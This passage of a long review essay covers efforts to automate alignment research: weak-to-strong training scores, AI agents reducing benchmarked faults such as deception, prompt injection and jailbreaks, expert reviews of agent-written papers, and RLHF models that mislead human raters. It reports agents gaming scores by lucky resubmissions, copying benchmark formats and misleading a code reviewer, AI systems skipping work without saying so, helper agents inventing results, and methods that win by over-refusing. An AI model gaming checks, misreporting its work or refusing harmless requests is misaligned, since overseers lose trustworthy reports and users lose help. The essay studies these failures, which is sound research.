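| The second method | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

The best method scored 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result. The second method depended heavily on the strong model's judgments before training, and the strong model was much worse at judging code than mathematics.

The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method was more than a lucky fit to the chat data, because the agents had developed it on chat and the test's rules prevented anyone from adding a shortcut specific to mathematics. But the test used the same two models as before, so it doesn't show whether the method works on other models.

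The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, using Anthropic's own training systems and data about which replies were more helpful. The best version they found improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts of this test disagree about which method it used. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, and Clark repeats this. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the winning method failed. But the study identifies the method as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. If the study is right, nobody has reported how the method with a PGR of 0.97 performs on a production model.

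A plausible explanation for the failure is that EM Posterior can correct a wrong label only if the strong model clearly favors the other reply. In the earlier example, the strong model gave reply A a 20% chance of being better, which was enough to overturn the supervisor's label. If it had given A a 50% chance, the formula would have returned 0.6, the supervisor's own reliability, and the label would have stayed the same. Wen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4's base model (the model before it learns to act as an assistant) had preferences too weak to correct many labels.

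The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way. They had the model answer with a single letter, A or B, and never tried letting it reason first. A better version might work, and one failed attempt with one method is not much evidence about the others. Still, a laboratory could not have told from a PGR of 0.78 that the method depended on a condition its own model did not meet.

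Model size may also matter. Several ideas involving reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, mostly failed on the small models but might work on larger ones. A search that uses small models because they are cheap to run could therefore discard methods that a laboratory needs. A production team also has requirements that PGR doesn't measure and that Wen and colleagues describe as fuzzier than the score, such as whether a method uses hardware efficiently and fits the company's existing systems.

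### What the score stands for

The main objection to PGR is that it may be easy to compute and still not capture the hard part of supervising a superhuman system.

One reason is that calculating PGR requires correct answers, both to train the student that sets the ceiling and to score accuracy on the test. People can't calculate it for questions where they can't tell which answers are correct. Researchers would have to develop a method on questions they can answer and then trust it on questions they can't, and measuring PGR on the first kind does not establish that this is safe.

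PGR also depends on which answers the dataset counts as correct. In the chat dataset, the correct answer is the reply that was recorded as preferred. A student with a PGR of 1 agrees with those records as often as a fully supervised student does. If a certain kind of reply consistently fooled the people who recorded the preferences, a student would get a higher PGR by being fooled in the same way.

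Leike, who counts PGR as a measure of progress, accepts much of this. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that alignment researchers are still "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. He expects that once they can't, using current methods will feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

Anthropic responds that a good weak-to-strong method could help with the fuzzier problems. If the agents found one that worked across many domains, researchers could use it to train agents that are better at tasks such as planning research projects. But it would be difficult to judge whether the new agents plan projects well. The original experiment didn't require that kind of judgment because it had a hidden answer key, and there is no answer key for research planning.

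Wen and colleagues conclude that automating research is already practical when a program can grade the outcome. They think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. People would spend their time finding measures on which agents can keep improving for a long time without exploiting flaws in them. Wen and colleagues suggest having agents work on several datasets from different domains at once, then testing the results on new datasets.

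This leaves people with the harder work. Bowkis and colleagues use the study as an example of an early stage of automation, in which people invent the measure and agents optimise against it. They expect agents to invent the measures too at a later stage, and argue that flaws in those measures would be harder to spot. A flaw in a measure also affects every project that uses it as a target, not just the work that builds on a single result.

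Arcadia Impact has already seen agents invent measures without being asked. In another of its three experiments, the agents had to plant a backdoor in a model that further training would not remove. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The agents' first attempts got the highest possible score, so they could not improve any further on the existing measure. They made up harder tests and used them to develop a method that worked. When the team repeated the experiment, the agents did roughly the same thing.

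The team considers this by far the most successful of its three runs, and thinks the agents worked toward the purpose of the task because they could no longer pursue the score. This is encouraging for the hope that agents can help design evaluations. But the researchers still had to check the work, and the agents' descriptions of it became harder to understand as the run went on.

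## Reducing known faults that public benchmarks measure

In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents were scored against hidden correct answers. Many faults of language models have no such answer key, but public benchmarks measure them in a sample of situations. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could use these benchmarks to find training methods that reduce ten common faults. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and they trained small, freely available models with two to seven billion parameters.

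The researchers chose this work partly because they think it is relatively safe to automate. Bowkis and colleagues worry about research in which human judgement is wrong and nobody notices, but here benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works.

### What the revision changed

The paper came out in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. By early September, its authors had dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning ones researchers already know how to measure.

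Chen and colleagues also toned down the text in the revision. They originally wrote that the agents' methods preserved the models' general capabilities, but changed this to "largely preserving". They had also described "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" as determining whether a fix worked, while the revision mentions only "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The revised abstract adds that the human researchers in the study developed "one-shot" methods.

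The main figures are the same in both versions, so the most likely reason for the changes is that the original wording overstated the results. For example, the trained models became worse at following instructions. The word "objective" was also too strong, because language models grade the answers on some of the benchmarks.

### How the agents searched

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. They shared a leaderboard, a forum and a survey of earlier research. In each round, an agent wrote up a new method, had its code approved, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent the result to a separate program for scoring.

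The winning method for deception is an example of what the agents came up with. The small model, Gemma-2-2B, would correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital when asked plainly, but it could change its answer if the user offered a $200 tip for hearing what they wanted, or if the prompt already contained a false answer.

1. The agent collected the small model's own answers to plain questions.
2. It added pressure to the same questions and trained the model to give the same answers as before.
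3. It wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, and trained the model to accept the true one and correct the false one. Without these pairs, the model might have learned to contradict everything.
4. It added examples with ordinary formatting instructions, so that the model would not learn to ignore whatever a user adds to a question.

### Several benchmarks and a geometric mean

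A model can improve on one benchmark by learning something specific to it, so the agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful, the benchmarks covered three kinds of attack: adding a string of characters to the request, framing it as role-play, and rewording it.

On each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. Suppose a method closes 0.5 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.05 on a third:

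- arithmetic mean: (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.35
- geometric mean: (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05)^(1/3) ≈ 0.23

If the third gain had been zero, the arithmetic mean would still have been 0.33, but the geometric mean would have been zero. The geometric mean also gives agents a reason to work on the weakest benchmark. Raising the third gain from 0.05 to 0.10 adds about 0.06 to the score, while raising one of the others from 0.50 to 0.55 adds less than 0.01.

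To test whether the extra benchmarks mattered, the researchers had one team optimise for a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two benchmarks the team had not optimised for, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%), so its score under the geometric mean would have been zero.

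A larger test on jailbreaks had the same outcome. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark and improved on it, but the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on the other benchmarks. Some methods also scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed, so anyone who looked only at the benchmark would have picked a model that refused too much.

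### Checks on the model and on the agent

Each fault also had a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw. It tested the same fault in a different setting, to catch methods that worked only on the benchmarks the agents were optimising for. For example, the held-out test for prompt injection used a model that was operating tools. Some held-out tests were less demanding. The one for power seeking used different games from the same collection, so a method that exploited a quirk of the collection could still have passed.

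A method could also reduce a fault by damaging the model, so the program tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

This check misses large losses. The instruction test has 200 prompts, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 6.4 points either way, and the two intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that nothing changed.

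Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every method passed. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results aren't fully independent, because they share test prompts and some of the starting models, but the pattern still suggests a real decline that a check of one method at a time can't detect.

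Before training, each agent also had to write a short paper on how its method worked and why it should help. Nobody could change the text once the results were in, so an agent could not invent an explanation afterwards and present it as its original reasoning. A second copy of Opus 4.8 reviewed the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or that trained the small model on text from Claude or any larger model. A laboratory working on its most capable model has no stronger model to copy from, so a method that relied on copying would be of little use to it. Another reviewer checked that the code did what the paper described.

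### Results and the comparison with human researchers

The agents made progress on all ten faults, but the amount varied widely. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The table shows how much of the gap the best methods closed, as reported by Chen and colleagues. A human idea that failed the capability checks counts as zero, and the score it would have received without the checks is in brackets.

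| Fault | What the model does | Best agent method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Says what it knows is false, under pressure | 82% | 51% (68%) |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its material | 79% | 2% (15%) |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
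| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information | 57% | None submitted |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% | 0% (23%) |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | None submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | None submitted |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

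The comparison is unfair to the researchers, as the paper acknowledges. They had up to eight hours per idea but never saw a score, so they could not revise anything. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and saw the result each time. The geometric mean added to the researchers' disadvantage, because an idea that closed half the gap on two benchmarks but lost slightly on a third would score zero. The researcher would never learn which benchmark was responsible, while an agent could fix the problem in the next round.

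Anthropic's public summary makes the difference look larger than the table does. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%. The 20% is probably an average over all the human ideas, because the corresponding chart in the paper compares the average human idea with the agents' best. The best human idea closed 51%. Its core, like that of the agents' winning method, was to train the model to stick to its own honest answers under pressure.

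For a laboratory, cost may be the practical way to compare the agents with the researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea.

The researchers also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that current agents don't need a person to give them a starting idea, at least when they can test hundreds of methods. But the agents in both groups had read the same survey of human research, and most of their methods closely followed it. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods were variations on one known approach.

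### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even without cheating, just as keeping the luckiest random seed does. If 150 methods were all equally good, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average through luck alone.

Real methods differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead comes from being better. If the methods' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 15.5. The winner will be about 40 points above the average, and luck accounts for only about 2.7 of those points (2.6 × 4² / 15.5). The bias is therefore worst when the methods are nearly equal, as they often are near the end of a search.

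Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this bias raises the agents' figures. The standard remedy is to retest the winner on new data, because the luck that helped it rank first will not carry over. On the held-out benchmarks, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The researchers also tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted.

However, the researchers used the held-out benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Picking the best of three equally good methods adds a smaller bias, of about 0.85 standard deviations. Petri was the only test that nobody had used to select methods.

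### What the Petri audits found

Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model tries to get another to behave badly. The researcher writes a short instruction naming the fault. An auditor model then makes up a new situation and talks to the model being tested. A judge model reads the conversation and scores the worst behaviour in it from 1 (safe) to 10. In this study, the conversations had one, three or five turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge.

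An audit tests a method in new situations, so it can expose one that works only on the benchmarks' fixed formats. But the judge can be wrong, and would probably make the same mistake each time.

The agents' methods made the models safer for almost every fault and conversation length, but the improvement in audit scores did not always match the improvement on the benchmarks. For prompt injection, the average audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to a perfect 1, and the benchmarks showed 79%. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28% of the way, while the benchmarks showed 82%. The two scales measure different things, so the percentages need not agree, but someone who saw only the benchmark result for deception would expect a more honest model than the audit found.

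The researchers also audited methods from further down the leaderboard for these two faults. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard scored 5.4, about the same as the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method produced an improvement of 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. So the auditor could detect little difference between the middle methods and the winners. With only four methods per fault, the researchers can't tell whether higher benchmark scores had stopped indicating safer models or whether such small models could not become much safer.

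### Suspected cheating

Agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent made its training data imitate a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some runs fell into more than one group. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

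These are the cases that a monitor flagged after the runs and Opus 4.8 then confirmed. The true rate could be higher, particularly because the agents were also Opus 4.8, so the reviewer might miss a shortcut that it would itself judge acceptable. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early Claude Opus 4.8

To try having one model help align its successor, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158, so the successor was only slightly more capable. The early Opus had already received some training on alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

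Sonnet 5 could create training examples but could not change the training method. It worked on ten faults at once, because reducing one fault can make another worse. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, closed 72%.

This result is much better than the one Wen and colleagues got when they tried their agents' weak-to-strong method on a production model. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 attempts, which biases it upwards. And Anthropic's full training has to address far more than ten faults, so a similar score on these ten does not mean that the two models are equally well aligned.

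Sonnet 5 also had to pass checks that the model did not refuse more harmless requests or become more aware of being in a test. A week-long run by Opus 4.8 agents on an open model, GLM-4-32B, shows why the check on refusals was necessary. The highest-scoring submission in that run scored 48 but failed the check because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best score that passed was 22. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 had failed the refusal check.

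The winning model's refusal result was right at the limit. When agents submit hundreds of models, the winner has probably been lucky on both the score and the checks.

### What the benchmarks leave unmeasured

A benchmark can cover less than its name suggests. The deception benchmarks in this study measured whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Chen and colleagues treat lying on instruction as a different mechanism, and they required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the others. A method could therefore pass every deception benchmark and have no effect on a model that lies on instruction.

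The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive further training. Developers often use a lot of reinforcement learning to improve a model at tasks such as programming, and this could undo the gains from 30 minutes of training. Other faults may appear only when a model works by itself for days. Testing each fix would then require long runs, so agents could not try 150 methods in a weekend.

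Rare faults are hard to measure. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, an audit of 100 conversations has about a 1% chance of including a case. The 548 conversations in the GLM-4-32B audit would have about a 5% chance, unless the auditor happened to provoke the behaviour. With a million conversations a day, the same model would do it about 100 times a day.

A fault that nobody has thought of has no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the faults of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier ones. Developers could then build tests for the predicted faults before training a new system, but they could not check the predictions until that system existed.

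## Whole research papers judged by experts

An agent that writes a whole research paper has to decide what would count as an answer, which experiments to run and what the results imply. No benchmark measures all of this, so an expert usually judges the paper by reading it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write papers on two research questions and asked the people who knew those questions best to judge them.

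### Two questions with unpublished answers

The method, called a shadow evaluation, starts with a paper that researchers have written but not yet published. An agent receives the paper's central question, but not the paper, and writes its own paper. The researchers then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

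Both questions came from submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference:

- Personas. Can developers split a language model's personality into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights (the numbers that make it up)? For example, a developer can train a copy of a model on cheerful text and subtract the old weights from the new ones. Adding some of that difference to the model should make it more cheerful.
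- Tables. TabPFN is a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it has seen. The agent had to design an alarm that detects harmful changes, ignores harmless ones and exploits something specific to this kind of model.

Only the first question is about alignment. The second is about reliability more generally.

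For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credit for GPUs. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave the persona paper a 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper a 1 (strong reject).

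### What the original authors objected to

David Africa of the AI Security Institute, who reviewed the persona paper, thought the agent had picked its five traits by hand: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. He would have preferred an established set of personality traits. The results did not hold up when the agent extended the list to ten.

He also distrusted the main measure, the share of a model's words that appeared on a list for each trait. The agent had trained the models on text typical of the trait, so a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. A model trained on formal letters might write "pursuant" more often without becoming more formal in any other way. Finally, in the agent's own results, changing the weights worked no better than an existing method of adjusting the model's internal activity, and he could not see what anyone would use the new method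 for.

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper. The agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat methods that work on any model, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent also proposed an alarm based on the model's confidence. The alarm beat two published methods on artificial changes to the data, but the paper did not compare the methods on real changes, where the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

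Neither reviewer accused the agent of inventing results. Nguyen praised the paper for documenting its limitations thoroughly, but both reviewers complained that the writing made it hard to tell what mattered.

### What a less informed reviewer would have missed

The worst mistake in the TabPFN paper was to conclude from six failed signals that no signal could work. A reviewer needed no special knowledge to catch this, and the agent's own AI reviewer caught it. That reviewer was a separate AI agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. It also criticised the hand-picked traits and the word lists in the persona paper.

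Other parts of the reviews drew on knowledge that an outsider would probably lack. The TabPFN paper's main text and appendix described the confidence alarm in two different ways. Nguyen recognised one description as an existing method and the other as part of a different existing method, so the alarm was not new in either case. Someone who didn't know those methods might have thought the idea was original but confusingly written. The AI reviewer did call some of the work "off-the-shelf".

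In the persona experiments, the agent had tried and failed to produce harmful behaviour such as reward hacking. David Africa knew that such behaviour is hard to produce, and he suspected that the small training sets the agent had made itself had caused the failure. An outsider might instead take the failure as evidence that the traits don't affect such behaviour.

Specialist knowledge also helped him see what was valuable. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in general. The agent found that training on the style of such a model, without the harmful content, did not have this effect. He considered this significant because it went against what specialists expected, though it may sound obvious to an outsider. The AI reviewer dismissed a similar result as "close to definitional".

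These examples are suggestive, but nobody asked non-specialists to review the same papers, so the study doesn't measure how much they would have missed.

Kirgis and colleagues found some faults in the agents' logs that did not appear in the papers. The persona agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours because an early test looked promising. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Someone who reads only the finished paper can't tell whether an abandoned idea was better and deserved a second test.

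### How much two rejections can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents fail. An agent with a 50% chance of writing an acceptable paper would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and even one with a 78% chance would do so about 5% of the time. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for an agent's chance of at least a weak acceptance. At that rate, two papers would both be rejected about half the time.

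The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. They co-authored the study, and some of its lead researchers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. The study discloses all of this, and the reviews are specific enough for other experts to check against the persona paper, whose original is now public.

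The descriptions of how the agents failed are more informative than the two scores. When the researchers gave the TabPFN question to another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it also ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new, though it did use a dataset with real changes. These weaknesses are unlikely to be specific to one setup, since they also appeared in a different model running in different software.

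The study's more basic limitation for the question of supervision is that both papers were bad. It shows that experts can reject weak work and explain why. A paper that is good enough to accept but contains a serious error is more dangerous, and the study can't show how often experts would catch such an error.

### When two committees judge the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, before AI agents could write papers, the NeurIPS organisers measured how consistently experts judge them by sending about a tenth of submissions to two committees that did not know each other's decisions. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the 2021 experiment and compared it with the earlier one in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

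| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| The same figure if committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The 2021 total includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers. In both years, a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

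Many of these disagreements were about taste. In 2021, the organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. In 48% of the answers, the leaders said the paper was borderline. They stood by their own decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

But in some cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. Each committee normally had at least three reviewers, so a serious error can get past several qualified people.

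Disagreement rates don't reveal the errors that both committees miss. Suppose 100 papers each contain a serious flaw, and each committee independently notices 60 of the flaws. Both committees will notice 36, only one will notice another 48, and neither will notice the remaining 16. The committees will disagree about the 48, but the 16 will look like sound papers. If both committees share a mistaken belief that hides the flaws, they may miss all 100 and agree perfectly. Cortes and Lawrence make the same point with two committees that accept papers with long reference lists, whose decisions would be consistent but not correct.

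This also affects how to read another of their results. They used a statistical model to split reviewers' scores into a part shared by reviewers of the same paper and a part particular to each reviewer. After correcting for some reviewers being harsher than others, they found that the two parts were about equal. They call the shared part objective, but it would also include any error that all the reviewers made.

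Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 conference's review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Seven years later, the accepted papers' review scores had no significant correlation with their citation counts. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. This makes the two rejections by Nguyen and David Africa easier to trust than two acceptances would have been. However, citations measure influence, and an influential paper can be wrong.

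### AI reviewers and confirmed errors

If AI systems write papers much faster than people can read them, labs will want AI systems to review the papers too. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluation raised many of the experts' objections, but they listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the objections as equally important. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

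The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but this doesn't show that it could tell good papers from bad. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. Nobody tested the agents' reviewer on a good paper.

A better test uses papers with confirmed errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced one such benchmark, SPOT, which contains only errors that a paper's own authors admitted or that a retraction notice describes. A model can still lose marks for finding a real error that nobody has recorded, because the scoring counts it as a false alarm. It can also get credit for naming the right theorem when its explanation of the error is irrelevant. The paper therefore recommends that experts check what the models report, especially in specialised fields.

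SPOT can contain only errors that people eventually noticed. A model with a perfect score would be very useful for catching ordinary mistakes, but it might still miss errors that a whole field makes, which are the ones that make a task hard to supervise.

### Unfinished work that looks finished

Reviewers also rely on the author's account of the work, and an AI author's account can be misleading. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives several examples from his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically replied immediately that it had not.

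In another case, an AI system built a dataset of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but each question contained the result of one step. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the system showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately identified the flaw. So a reviewer may need to ask about problems directly, even when the AI system can identify them.

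Greenblatt finds that a second AI system helps as a reviewer but has four recurring problems:

- An agent that sets up its own reviewer sometimes gives it instructions that lead to a less critical review.
- A persuasive report can convince the reviewer that the work succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewer has instructions to look for the very kind of cheating that took place.
- Reviewers can prefer worse work, because agents that cheat and exaggerate achieve less but appear to have achieved more.
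- Reviewers often miss cheating unless someone tells them what kind to look for.

He suspects this behaviour comes from training that rewards work for looking successful when success is hard to check. The same problem arises when people do the rating. In April 2026, he gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own, which are unusually long and difficult. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work.

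Kirgis and colleagues saw less of it. They examined the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agents caught every case before the final draft. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

The newer model may explain some of the difference. The main agents also had explicit instructions to double-check their helpers' work. The study defined reward hacking narrowly, though some of its collaborators considered settling early for a negative result a similar failing.

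The two accounts agree that agents tended to acknowledge shortcomings instead of fixing them. Greenblatt's agents would describe missing work as a known limitation, and the agents in the shadow evaluation answered serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Such revisions make a paper more honest but not much better, so a reviewer who rewards candour may give it too much credit.

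### Empirical and conceptual research

These difficulties can make whole papers hard to supervise, but science has still made progress with fallible reviewers. Carlsmith argued in 2025 that much alignment research should benefit from the methods science already uses. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it. In the simplest kind, which he calls "number go up", they check whether a score has improved, as in the experiments on weak-to-strong training. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they ask fuzzier questions about whether an experiment was well designed and what it implies. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing.

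Carlsmith considers the record of normal science fairly strong because scientists can test ideas against new observations and check mathematics by formal methods. Even when reviewers disagree about a paper, a later experiment can settle the matter. Alignment researchers are unusually well placed to run such experiments because they can change a model, look inside it and repeat a test within hours, while a cell biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

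One of his examples of empirical alignment research is the finding that a model trained to write insecure code can become misaligned in other ways. Another team can repeat this training with different data or a different model. His examples of conceptual research include attempts to define agency mathematically and early arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. The 2018 proposal for debate was also conceptual at first, because no one could yet test it with capable models.

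Carlsmith calls "humans think about it" a comparatively weak way to evaluate research, citing how long disagreements in philosophy and politics persist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, complained of a similar case in alignment research, where people had spent ten years trying to decide whether he or Paul Christiano was right. Carlsmith notes that philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they disagree about the answers, so experts could still help train an AI system to produce good philosophy. He is still more worried about evaluating this kind of work than any other.

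One objection is that ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgement. Suppose some studies find that nerve cells take about 1 millisecond to reabsorb a chemical signal, and others find about 10. The researchers who found 1 millisecond may have measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells and assumed that it had been reabsorbed, when most of it had drifted away. Repeating the experiments would give the same two numbers, so to find the mistake, someone has to ask whether the experiment measures what the researchers think it does.

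Carlsmith replied that his distinction concerns how people evaluate an idea, not what kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions. Likewise, noticing the mistaken assumption about nerve cells takes conceptual thinking, but once someone has pointed it out, researchers can check it with an experiment.

The persona paper fits this reply quite well. Whether word lists measure personality is a conceptual question, but once a reviewer has asked it, researchers can test the lists by having people rate the same text. Experiments would help less with another objection, that the method has no clear use. Experiments also can't prove that no internal signal will ever work for TabPFN, although finding one that works would disprove this.

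The objection then applies to mistakes that nobody points out. As with bugs in code, an expert can usually confirm a gap that an AI system points out, but can't confirm that nothing is missing. The same is true of the many small choices within a study, which worried Pfau in his exchange with Leike.

Carlsmith answered that this problem isn't specific to alignment. A company that asks an AI system for a better model design also can't tell which good ideas the system failed to mention. If the system isn't deliberately withholding ideas, companies have strong commercial reasons to improve its suggestions, and alignment research would benefit from those improvements.

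This is a good reason to expect progress on empirical work, but it applies less well to research with no close commercial counterpart. Carlsmith himself points out that a mistake in alignment research can do far more harm than a wasted training run.

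## Human raters misled by models trained on their approval

Training a model to win reviewers' approval discourages only the errors they catch, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic experiment on this with human raters. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings, then trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

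This training directly improves only the reward model's score, which can rise without the answers becoming more accurate or people liking them better.

### The experiment

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (about 3,700 words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

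The raters were 35 experienced readers hired online and ten engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program, and could run the programs and write their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, and the other on people's verdicts on this kind of question. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests. This resembled what the students did, since in a pilot they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

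| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as a case study, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than guessing and can't be explained by random mistakes.

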